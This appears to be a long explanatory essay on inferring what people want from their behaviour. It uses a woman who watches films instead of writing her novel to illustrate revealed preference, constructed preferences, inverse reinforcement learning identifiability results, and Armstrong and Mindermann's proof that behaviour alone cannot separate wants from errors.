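The argument is stronger when the easy method has been well known for a long time. Suppose a person who wants a result has a 10 per cent chance each year of taking up the method, and a person who doesn't want it never will. One year without the method is weak evidence of indifference, because 90 per cent of those who want the result would also have gone without it. After thirty years, only about 4 per cent of them would still not have taken it up, if each year's chance is independent of the others. If the woman has known for thirty years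 that she could write before breakfast, has had the time, and has never tried it, her friend has a good case. A single train journey is much weaker evidence, closer to one year without the method.

### Wishes she would have if she knew more

Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, by contrast, want governments and firms to arrange choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". To do that, someone has to decide which choices express what people want and which are mistakes. Sunstein and the economist Hunt Allcott, quoted by Špecián, proposed relying on choices that are well informed, considered and active (not simply the default), and putting long-run choices before impulsive ones.

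By these rules, the man can learn little from the woman's day of films, because she may not have known that she had the draft and may have chosen each film on impulse. Her long-standing wish to write would count for more. Špecián objects that the rules are vague, because any threshold for enough information or thought would be arbitrary. The ideal of complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control is clear, but no human being has ever chosen under those conditions.

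His other objections concern the rules themselves. More knowledge can change what a person enjoys, as when the same glass of wine tastes different to an expert than to a beginner. If the woman spent five years learning to write, she might come to love it, but we could not necessarily infer what she wants now from her preferences then. Giving priority to long-run wishes is also risky if people adopt some of them to impress others. In that case, a friend who hid the films from the woman would be helping her live up to a story she tells about herself.

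This objection is weaker when the person has nothing to gain by impressing anyone. If the woman had mentioned the novel only in a private diary, her long-run wish would deserve more weight, though she might still be flattering herself.

### What she would do in other circumstances

A real preference can also be understood as the part of a model of a person that stays the same when her circumstances change. On this view, anyone who claims to know what the woman wants should be able to predict what she would do if she had different information, were in a different place, or expected other people to act differently. Someone who says the man in the well wants to pay a million dollars for a rope would predict that he would turn down a free one, which is absurd, so the claim is false. By the same test, the residents who shopped at the large store did want small shops if they would have voted for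 the levy.

This view makes the dispute on the train easier to settle. If the woman opens her manuscript when she is rested, in a quiet room, and knows the draft exists, the man was wrong, even if she never writes on a train.

It is hard to decide which changes of circumstance are relevant. Most people would write for a day if someone paid them £10,000, and almost nobody would write during a fire, but neither fact is much evidence of whether they want to write a novel. A quiet room seems like a fair test because it removes an obstacle, whereas the £10,000 seems to add a new motive. A friend's praise could be described either way, since it might remove a writer's groundless fear that her work is bad or give her a reason to write that has nothing to do with the book.

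### When there may be nothing to find

Some researchers think that people often have no ranking until they have to answer a question or make a choice, a view psychologists call constructed preference. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students explained that his view of the long shot had changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". He does not seem to have misread a value he already had in mind. Another said that he had used "two different models" for choosing and pricing, and saw no reason to change either answer.

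The economist Robert Sugden has questioned whether people have coherent preferences beneath their errors. Špecián draws on this criticism to argue that once an observer removes every influence of the situation, there may be nothing coherent left. If so, the woman might have no general attitude towards writing a novel for the man to be right or wrong about. She is enthusiastic when friends ask about her plans and reluctant when the file is open in front of her, and there may be nothing else about her that settles which reaction is the real one.

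The evidence supports this view better for some preferences than for others. Hardly anyone needs to construct a preference for a free rope over one that costs a million dollars. The bets were unfamiliar and designed to be almost equally good on average, so how people were asked could more easily change their answers. The participants in the study of life stories repeated their choices 74 per cent of the time, but this may not mean that their preferences were fairly stable. They faced the same question twice, and people who construct an answer from the same materials may well construct the same one again. A better test would be to have them compare two lives on one occasion and put a price on each life on another.

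### Recording values instead

Edelman proposes replacing revealed preference with a record of people's values as well as their choices. He defines a value as a certain kind of policy about what to pay attention to, such as looking for chances to be honest with friends. Some policies of attention are only means to an end. For example, a driver watches the road to avoid a crash, and would happily stop if the car could drive itself. Edelman counts a policy as a value only if the person sees it as part of the life she wants or of a good friendship.

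He suggests interview questions to tell the two apart. An interviewer can ask whether the person would drop the policy if she could get its benefits without it, or would let a clone carry it out for her. To check whether she really has the policy, the interviewer can ask about recent occasions when it applied. Someone who looks for chances to be open with friends should remember several, including some that she let pass.

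Edelman gives the example of Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job because otherwise her children will not eat. She also believes in taking responsibility for her family. If she looked at many ways of taking responsibility and settled on this one, he would treat the job as an expression of her values. If she grabbed the first job that paid enough, he would say she was coping with a bad situation and would prefer a better one. He would count only the first kind of choice when judging what makes people better off.

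The man on the train could ask the woman whether she would let a clone write the novel if her name went on the cover. If she would be delighted, she probably wants to have a novel more than she wants to write one. If she would refuse, he could ask when she last noticed something she might use in it. Perhaps she listened to a couple quarrelling in the next row during a film.

Edelman admits that his method requires more introspection and eloquence than watching what people choose, and that its results are much harder to verify. He does not claim that interviews could supply as much data as economists or designers of recommendation systems need. The method also has some of the problems of relying on what people say, because a woman who wants to seem like a writer can invent an overheard quarrel. The man could ask to see her notebook, because notes from the past few months would be harder to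 invent, but he would then be relying on her behaviour again.

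## Recovering goals from behaviour by algorithm, and why several settings help

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of getting a machine to work out what somebody is trying to achieve from how they behave. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action according to how good it is, and the machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, an observer has a model of an agent's surroundings and knows its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and looks for a reward function that would explain that policy.

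Some users of the method only want a machine to copy an expert, such as a skilled driver. It then hardly matters whether the inferred rewards are what the driver cares about, as Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But it matters a lot to an observer who wants to predict what the driver will do somewhere new. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when their circumstances change. An observer who only copied what the woman did on the train would predict that she would choose films everywhere.

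### A house with two rooms

Suppose the woman is at home for a long holiday. The front room has a television, and the back room has a desk with her manuscript on it. At the start of every hour she picks a room and spends the hour there, watching films or writing.

The states in a model of this house are the situations she can be in, here the two rooms. The transitions give the probability of each next state after each action. While the door between the rooms is open, she always reaches the room she picks. The model also needs a discount factor, *γ* (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every hour she waits for it. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 to her when it is an hour away and 8.1 at two hours. Every hour of waiting shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so this discounting, unlike present bias, never makes her abandon a plan just because time has passed.

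In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy the best one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write their condition as follows, for every action *a*:

(*P* − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

*R* lists the reward of each state. *P* is a table of the transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, *P*ₐ is the same table when it takes action *a* everywhere, and *I* is the identity matrix. The expression (*I* − *γP*)⁻¹*R* gives the total discounted reward from each state onwards if the agent follows its policy. The condition therefore requires that, from every state, the policy leads to states at least as valuable on average as any other action would.

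Suppose the woman picks the front room every hour. Let an hour of films be worth *f* and an hour of writing *w*. Staying in the front room forever is worth *f* + 0.9*f* + 0.81*f* + … = 10*f*. Spending an hour in the back room and then watching films forever is worth *w* + 9*f*. Her choice is at least as good if 10*f* ≥ *w* + 9*f*, which simplifies to *f* ≥ *w*. This holds if films are worth 1 and writing 0, and also if films are worth 5 and writing 4.9.

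The condition also holds when every reward is zero, because every state is then worth zero and the left-hand side is zero whatever the agent does. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with an agent who cares about nothing, like the shopper who does not care which basket she gets. Amin and Singh point out that no amount of further observation can rule this out, and that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change behaviour.

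Ng and Russell suggested a rule of thumb for choosing among the possible reward functions. It favours those that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives, and it penalises large rewards. The rule ranks "films 5, writing 0" above "films 5, writing 4.9", so anyone using it would conclude that a woman who was torn between the two had no interest in writing. That conclusion may be good enough for copying her, but nothing she did supports it.

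### Rewards that cancel out

Many other reward functions also lead to the same behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to an existing function, often to help a machine learn faster. They showed that the best policies stay the same if the additions have the form

extra reward = *γ*Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

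where Φ (phi), called a potential, assigns any number at all to each state. Along any path, the amount added on entering a state cancels against the amount subtracted on the next step, so that all that remains is minus the potential of the state where the agent started. The agent gets that amount whatever it does.

For example, give the back room a potential of 10 and the front room a potential of 0, with *γ* at 0.9. The woman gets a bonus of 9 when she moves to the desk, loses 1 for every further hour she stays there, and loses 10 when she leaves. If she stays for ever, the discounted hourly losses add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which cancels the bonus. If she leaves after one hour, the discounted loss is 10 × 0.9 = 9, which also cancels it. So a woman who loves sitting down to write but enjoys each further hour less may behave exactly like one who has neither feeling.

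Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other: shaping, multiplying every reward by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. An observer who only wants to know how the woman ranks policies in this house can ignore all three changes. They can matter if he wants to know what she enjoys from hour to hour, or what she would do in another house.

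### When the agent usually does what is best

Real people do not always take the best action, so many methods use the noisy-choice model, the same one that Jern and colleagues tested on people's inferences. Here the value of an action, *Q*, includes the rewards it leads to later as well as the immediate one, and the model has an extra number, *β*. For any two actions *a* and *b*,

probability of *a* / probability of *b* = exp(*β* × (*Q* of *a* − *Q* of *b*))

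The rationality parameter *β* (beta, here unrelated to present bias) measures how reliably the agent takes the best action. At *β* = 0 it picks at random, and its choices become more reliable as *β* grows.

Suppose the woman watches films on 8 journeys out of 10 and writes on the other 2. If those are her true probabilities, films are 4 times as likely as writing, so

*β* × (*Q* of films − *Q* of writing) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

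| Rationality parameter | Value of films minus value of writing |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (very noisy) | 13.9 |
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 10 (very precise) | 0.139 |

She may like films far more than writing but choose carelessly, or like them very slightly more and choose with care. More journeys of the same kind would give a better estimate of the product but would never separate its two parts. Ten journeys give only a rough estimate even of the product, since someone who tossed a coin each time would have about a one in eighteen chance of watching films on at least eight of them.

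The observer could measure the difference in pounds by paying her to write. If an offer of £20 made her write on half of her journeys, films would be worth £20 more to her than writing, and *β* would be about 0.07 per pound. This assumes that she values the money at face value and that the offer doesn't change how she feels about the novel.

Even if the observer knows *β*, the noisy-choice model leaves the rewards undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that he can pick any number *v*(*s*) he likes for the value of being in each state, and there will always be exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the policy:

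*R*(*s*, *a*) = (1/*β*) ln *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* × (average *v* of the next state)

Here *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Counting the unknowns makes the result less surprising. With *n* states and *k* actions there are *nk* rewards to find, but the policy gives only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers undetermined, one for each state.

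Suppose the woman picks films with probability 0.8 in both rooms, and that *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.9. The table gives two of the reward functions that fit her choices.

| Choice | Reward if both rooms have value 0 | Reward if the back room has value 10 |
|---|---|---|
| In the front room, pick films | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| In the front room, pick writing | −1.61 | −10.61 |
| In the back room, pick films | −0.22 | 9.78 |
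| In the back room, pick writing | −1.61 | −0.61 |

In the middle column, she finds writing a little less pleasant than films, wherever she is. In the right-hand column, she dreads going to the desk and feels great relief when she gets up from it. An observer who watched her only in this house could not tell which was true, however long they watched.

Some methods assign probabilities to reward functions instead of choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir did this in 2007 by using Bayes' rule to combine the agent's actions with prior knowledge. This reports the observer's uncertainty better than choosing one function does, but it adds no evidence. The two reward functions in the table predict the same behaviour, so their likelihood ratio is always 1.

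Economists had met the same difficulty, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones. It also allows for a further ambiguity, that rewards can take any value in situations the agent's policy never reaches.

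The observer can resolve the ambiguity by adding an assumption that singles out one reward function. This is called normalisation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how such a constraint can leave a unique answer. For instance, if he assumes that picking films has a reward of 0 in both rooms, then picking writing must have a reward of −1.39 in both. But this assumption excludes the woman who dreads the desk, and he makes it before looking for any evidence about her.

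### A second layout

Observing the same agent in different surroundings can supply the missing evidence. Suppose boxes block the door to the back room and take five hours of unrewarding work to clear. The observer sees the woman watch films all day. Let an hour of films be worth 1 to her, and assume she always does what is best for her.

She would leave the boxes alone if writing were worth nothing to her, but also if it were worth 1.5 an hour. Films for ever are worth 10 to her, and writing for ever would be worth 15 if she could start at once. After five hours of clearing, the 15 shrinks to 0.9⁵ × 15, or about 8.9, which is less than 10. So with the door blocked, the observer can't tell whether she wants to write.

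If someone clears the boxes for her, she will go to the desk if she values writing at 1.5 and stay where she is if she values it at 0.

More layouts would show how much she wants to write. If three hours of boxes do not stop her but four hours do, an hour of writing is worth between 1.37 and 1.52 times as much to her as an hour of films. The observer could learn no more than this ratio from any arrangement of boxes.

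He could have learned all this from the blocked house if he had known her whole policy, because it would include what she would do with only three hours of clearing left, which he never saw.

### Choosing the surroundings

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first comes from the units and starting point of the reward scale, which no experiment can determine and which don't affect behaviour. The second comes from seeing too few environments, and experiments can remove it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which develops this approach, notes that most earlier work inferred rewards from a single fixed environment.

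To show how much experiments could achieve, Amin and Singh imagine an observer who can rearrange the transitions freely. He first gives the agent choices between pairs of states and keeps the preferred state from each pair. With 100 states, he finds the best one in 7 rounds and the worst in 7 more. Then, for each of the other states, he lets the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. If the agent takes the gamble when the chance of the best state is 60 per cent but not when it is 40, the value of staying lies between 40 and 60 per cent of the way from worst to best. Each round is a single experiment that tests all the states and halves the range for each. Seven rounds of gambles place every state to within 1 per cent, which brings the total to about 21 experiments.

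This result requires an agent that always acts optimally and an observer who sees its complete policy. The agent's rewards must also come from the states themselves, so that the gambles don't affect what the states are worth to it. Even then, the observer learns only where each state's value lies between the best and the worst, and an agent that cares about nothing could produce any behaviour the observer sees.

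Few observers have such power over an agent's surroundings. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated an agent in mazes of 100 squares where the observer could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still got the value of at least one square wrong by more than 5 on average. They instead chose each new maze so that, even in the worst case, the agent's behaviour would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that the number of experiments this approach needs exceeds that of the best possible plan by at most a logarithmic factor.

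### When two environments are enough

Under the noisy-choice model, Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows an agent's policy in just two environments, if they differ enough, can work out every reward up to a single constant added to all of them. Because the result assumes that he already knows *β*, he can also learn the size of the differences between rewards, which Amin and Singh's observer cannot. If he doesn't know *β*, he can work out the rewards only up to an added constant and a multiplying constant.

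The environments must differ in their transitions or in how much the agent discounts the future. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this difference is sufficient unless shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward function. The observer could not tell that function from the true one, because both would explain the observed behaviour equally well.

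The woman who dreads the desk shows how a second environment helps. Suppose her sister starts using the back room half the time, at random, so the woman gets to the desk only half the times she picks writing. She feels the dread whenever she decides to go, even if the room turns out to be taken. With the rewards in the middle column of the table, she would still pick writing 20 per cent of the time. With those in the right-hand column, she would pick it only 0.3 per cent of the time, because she would feel the dread at every attempt but would get to the desk, and feel the relief of leaving it, only half the time.

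The proof assumes both policies are known exactly, but small errors in estimating them matter more when the environments are very similar. If the sister used the room only 1 per cent of the time, the woman who dreads the desk would pick writing about 18.6 per cent of the time instead of 20. Detecting that difference reliably would take thousands of choices.

Cao and colleagues also found a case in which one environment is enough. If an activity ends at a known time, the agent has less and less future to consider as the end approaches, so its choices begin to show what it enjoys at the moment. An observer who sees how its policy changes over that time can recover the rewards up to a constant, provided that the rewards are the same at every hour and the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. To use this method, the man on the train would also have to know how much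 the woman values whatever she has at the end of the journey, including any finished pages, and he would have to watch many such journeys.

Researchers have recently looked for weaker requirements and less demanding experiments. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that an observer can sometimes make correct predictions about new environments without fully determining the rewards. It is sufficient that the transition tables of the environments he has seen are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

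*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change the weight of an object, but it needs a skilled person to show the robot how to handle it each time. The paper presents methods for choosing environments, with guarantees on how many demonstrations the methods need. Its authors believe these are the first methods with such guarantees.

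A person's surroundings can also include other people's choices. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when two agents respond to each other, watching one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to recover an agent's rewards. In some games, it is not even enough to find substitute rewards that would lead to roughly the same responses. Someone who had only seen the woman with a sister who wanted company might not be able to predict how she would respond to a sister who left her alone.

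### When the observer's assumptions are slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that an observer who is wrong only about *β* still ranks the agent's policies correctly and misjudges just the scale of the rewards, as long as *β* is the same in every situation. They also showed that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead him to a reward function with different best policies. At the time, they presumed that a small error in these would still give him roughly the right answer.

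Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. They prove that even the smallest error in the discount factor or the transitions can put the inferred function at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which they describe as very large.

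Reward shaping explains how this can happen. The bonus of 9 for sitting down at the desk and the later losses of 1 an hour cancel exactly if *γ* is 0.9. If *γ* is really 0.89, the losses add up to about 8.1, so going to the desk and staying there gains the woman about 0.9. With a potential of 1,000 instead of 10, it would gain her about 91. An observer who assumes 0.9 could therefore explain her film-watching with a reward function that makes writing far better than films at her true discount factor.

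Few observers would choose such a strange explanation, and Skalse and Abate accept that the result may not hold if there are good grounds for restricting the possible rewards. In the house with boxes, each room had a single fixed reward, so there could be no bonuses that cancel out. The observer concluded that writing was worth between 1.37 and 1.52 times as much as films. If *γ* had really been 0.88 instead of the 0.9 he assumed, the right range would have been 1.47 to 1.67, so his small mistake would have caused a fairly small error. But he would need to know that her rewards really are that simple, and he cannot learn this from her behaviour in one house.

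Small errors in the observed policy can also have large effects. Skalse and Abate prove this for every model in which the policy changes continuously with the rewards, including the noisy-choice model. In that model, someone who picks films 50.1 per cent of the time and someone who picks them 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate's measure of distance ignores the strength of a preference, so it treats this reversal as complete. That seems too strict if the observer only wants to predict what a nearly indifferent person will do. It is more reasonable if the observer is building a machine that will always act on the inferred preference, although even then the person would lose little.

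An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. The man on the train, for example, makes this mistake if the carriage was too noisy for writing. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that such a mistake can sometimes be catastrophic.

The noisy-choice model tolerates more error if the observer only wants to know which policy would be best for the agent. Skalse and Abate prove that he will identify that policy even if the formula for the noise is wrong, as long as in every situation the agent takes every action some of the time and the best ones most often. A model that assumes perfect choices lacks this tolerance. But the woman may not meet the condition. If weak self-control makes her watch films on eight journeys out of ten when writing would be better for her, the observer will infer that films are better, and he will become more certain of it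 as he sees more journeys.

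## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

An observer who knew that weak self-control kept the woman from writing could allow for it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that he can't work out both what she wants and how she goes wrong from her behaviour alone, even if he knows what she would do in every possible situation. He must also assume something he can't learn from her behaviour.

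They describe a person with two functions: a reward function *R*, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner *p*, their name for a decision process, which turns the reward function into a policy *π*:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

The planner contains all the woman's good sense and all her failings, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and weak self-control. The observer sees only the policy. To explain it, he needs a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

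The theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

For example, suppose the woman is only ever in a noisy carriage or a quiet room, and in each she either writes or watches films, so she has four possible policies. Suppose also that she has one of three reward functions: she prefers writing, she prefers films, or she doesn't care. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible planners.

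Say she watches films in the carriage and writes in the quiet room. If she likes writing better, 16 of the 64 planners produce this policy, since they can do anything with the other two reward functions. The number is also 16 if she likes films better or doesn't care. An observer who thinks all planners equally likely therefore gets a likelihood ratio of 1 from her complete policy, and learns nothing about what she wants.

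He could instead give more weight to planners that usually get people what they want. Her writing in the quiet room would then be evidence that she likes writing. But this weighting would be a normative assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake and which expresses a want. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the difficulty to David Hume's point that nobody can derive how things ought to be from how they are without a further assumption.

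An observer who knows the agent's planner may still find that several reward functions fit, as in the house with two rooms, but he can often narrow them down by changing her surroundings. That doesn't help when he doesn't know the planner, because the policy he is trying to explain already covers all surroundings. Asking her doesn't help either, because the policy also includes her answer to every possible question. To learn from her answers, he would have to assume that they are true, or that they are false in some particular way.

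A wrong guess matters if somebody acts on it. Suppose a helper has to book the woman either a day of writing or a day of films, and the better day is worth 1 to her and the worse day −1. If he picks the worse day, she loses 2 compared with the better one. If he knows nothing about her wants and tosses a coin, her average loss is 1, half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann use a proof from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues to show that no strategy can guarantee an average loss below half the maximum.

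### Explanations that fit everything she does

Three explanations are available for any policy whatever. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what she does (1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other) | She takes the action with the highest reward |
| Indifferent | Nothing (every reward is 0) | She does what she does, whatever the rewards are |
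| Perfectly anti-rational | To avoid exactly what she does (−1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other) | She takes the action with the lowest reward |

If we assume the woman is perfectly rational, then she wanted to watch those films in that order, in that carriage, after three hours' sleep, and if she writes on Saturday, she wanted to do that too. On this assumption, she has never made a mistake, and even leaving her manuscript shut because she thought it was lost would not count as one. The man across the aisle comes close to assuming this when he infers her wishes directly from the films she watched.

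If she is indifferent, she watches the films and later writes without caring about either. If she is anti-rational, she chose each film because she hated it, and she will write on Saturday because it is what she least wants to do.

The observer can also reverse a sensible explanation and still fit the behaviour. Suppose she wants to write but tends to put it off. She would behave the same way if she wanted not to write, but her planning first reversed that preference and then put off the writing as before. Someone who believed this second explanation and wanted to help her would try to stop her from writing, for example by hiding the manuscript.

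### Why simplicity may not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. It looks promising here because "she wants to write but is easily distracted" sounds much simpler than a separate reward for everything she will ever do.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of something. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because one line of code can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because hardly any such list can be printed by a program much shorter than the list itself.

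The degenerate explanations seem to require a huge list of actions. But they only require a program that generates the list, and every other explanation that fits already contains one. Suppose the shortest program for any explanation of the woman's behaviour is a million bits long. A few more instructions can apply its planner to its reward function, which gives her policy. A few more can build a planner that always returns that policy, and add a reward function that is always zero. If these instructions take 100 bits, the indifferent explanation takes at most 1,000,100. In general, with *K* for Kolmogorov complexity and *c* for the length of the extra instructions,

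*K*(indifferent explanation) ≤ *K*(any explanation that fits) + *c*

The same argument applies to the perfectly rational and anti-rational explanations. Reversing a sensible explanation is even easier, because it takes little more than two minus signs.

The value of *c* depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character and needs millions for any other, which would make the degenerate explanations far more complex than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the extra instructions are short. Most ordinary languages seem to qualify, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

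Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate explanations still do well if the measure also penalises slow programs, although for two of the three, the planner must be able to read the reward function's code. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three, but an observer could get round it by calling the woman indifferent on weekdays and perfectly rational at weekends.

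### What is proved and what is argued

The bound shows that the degenerate explanations are close in complexity to the simplest one, but not that they are simpler than the sensible one. Small differences in length can greatly change how probable an explanation is, because the usual way of turning complexity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit. If the sensible explanation were the simplest and the indifferent one were 100 bits longer, the sensible one would start out about 10³⁰ times as probable. If the reversed explanation were 10 bits longer, the sensible one would start out about a thousand times as probable as the reversed one.

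So Occam's razor fails badly only if the sensible explanation is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and they describe most of their case as qualitative.

One reason is that human error is complicated. In an experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of behaviour has to specify the strength of this effect for each product and person, and do the same for every other bias. Another reason is that people disagree about what is sensible. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people within one culture disagree about which choices between gambles are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann add that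 thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

An explanation that accounts for complex human errors can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If a wish to write and a particular set of weaknesses really do produce what the woman does, the shortest program for her policy might start by describing that wish and those weaknesses. The degenerate explanations would then have to contain the sensible one, so they would be slightly longer.

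The argument also seems to undermine physics. A physicist explains events by laws and starting conditions. Someone could propose that the universe started out empty and that its only law is that exactly the events we observe happen. By the same construction, this theory is nearly as simple as the best theory in physics, yet few physicists would give up Occam's razor because of it. One difference is that a physicist who only wants to predict events can accept a strange division between laws and starting conditions, while the man on the train needs the right division because he wants to know which part of the woman's behaviour comes from her wishes.

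Armstrong and Mindermann have a better argument than complexity alone. A sensible explanation implies how large a mistake the woman makes in each situation, whereas the degenerate ones imply that she never makes one or always does the worst thing possible. If no short program can compute her mistakes from her policy, the sensible explanation must contain more information than the policy, and so be longer. Their evidence is that nobody has found such a program, which is fairly weak because nobody has ever had a person's complete policy to try one on. Disagreements between people are stronger evidence, because if Americans and Indians divide the same behaviour into wants and errors differently, the simplest division can agree with at most one of them.

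The peer reviews that the NeurIPS conference (2018) published with the paper raise similar doubts about the submitted draft. One reviewer complained that it made strong claims about people without any experiments. Another thought that its theorem about reward functions added little to the earlier proof by Everitt and colleagues, and that the draft did not justify its assumption that people's biases remain complex even when one knows their policy. The authors' reply persuaded this reviewer about the assumption, but not about the theorem's novelty.

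*The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, which sets out a programme for a mathematical theory of agents, takes the opposite view to Armstrong and Mindermann and includes a conjecture about when behaviour fixes an agent's goals. In the discussion below it, a reader asked whether one could change the goals slightly without affecting the best behaviour. One can, for example by changing the value of everything that would follow an action the agent never takes. The author agreed that this made the conjecture false as stated, and suggested ways to repair it. So nobody has yet proved either that simplicity is enough to find a person's wants or that it is not.

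### People seem to do it every day

Many people reject the theorem when they first hear it because they often work out what others want. The woman's friend might say that the woman wants to write and that the films were a lapse. The woman agrees, and on Saturday she writes, as her friend predicted. The friend seems to have done what Armstrong and Mindermann call impossible.

They reply that the theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation. The online post *Using lying to detect human values* suggests that these assumptions come from people's models of their own values, which evolution reused for interpreting others. Since these models are similar from person to person, people largely agree about who wants what and who is being irrational.

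On this account, neither of the friend's successes independently confirms her explanation. Every explanation that fits the woman's policy implies that she will write on Saturday, including the one on which she hates writing. So the prediction shows only that the friend knows what the woman will do. The woman's agreement is better evidence, since she knows things about her own thoughts that her friend doesn't. But if she interprets herself with the same kind of model as her friend, she will tend to agree even where the model is wrong.

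The friend's judgement still has value despite this reply. If the shared assumptions are true of people, she knows what the woman wants, and she can reasonably dismiss the anti-rational explanation even though she can't disprove it. The theorem shows that she needs some assumptions, but not that evolution supplied them. The differences between Americans and Indians suggest that some come from upbringing.

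### Agents unlike us

If the assumptions work because people resemble each other, they should become unreliable for agents that don't resemble people. A chess program might lose every game as fast as it can. A person who played like this would probably be a beginner or joking. But the program may be skilfully playing a variant in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces, or it may want to win and always pick its worst move. Its play would look the same in both cases. Nobody would seriously suspect a person of the second, but a single misplaced minus sign could cause it in a program.

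Armstrong and Mindermann give a subtler example about poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the unlikely pair. The two wishes are exact opposites in this hand, but each leads her to call when combined with the corresponding belief about Bob's cards.

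If Alice is a computer program, an observer may be able to settle the question by reading her code. One version of the program estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the observer has to assume that a quantity labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. If Alice is human, the observer would first have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain.

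He could instead watch what a human Alice does when she has seen Bob's cards. If she still calls when she knows she will win, and folds when she knows she will lose, he will conclude that she wants the money. This is a good test, but it relies on the assumption that people do what they want when they know the facts and the choice is easy.

### Assumptions that could fill the gap

*Using lying to detect human values* proposes a way to learn people's models of themselves. A developer would train an AI system to recognise when people are lying about facts, then apply it to what they say about their values. If the woman says she wants to write a novel and shows no signs of lying, the system would count this as evidence that she wants to. The method requires the normative assumption that lying about values looks like lying about facts.

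A reader of the post objects that most people who claim values they don't have believe what they are saying. They think of themselves as kind or fond of animals, and don't notice when their behaviour suggests otherwise. A lie detector would not catch them, so at best the method would expose people who know they don't want what they say they want. Another commenter notes that "I value animals" conveys much less than "I value animals more than economic growth", so the system would learn most from statements that compare things.

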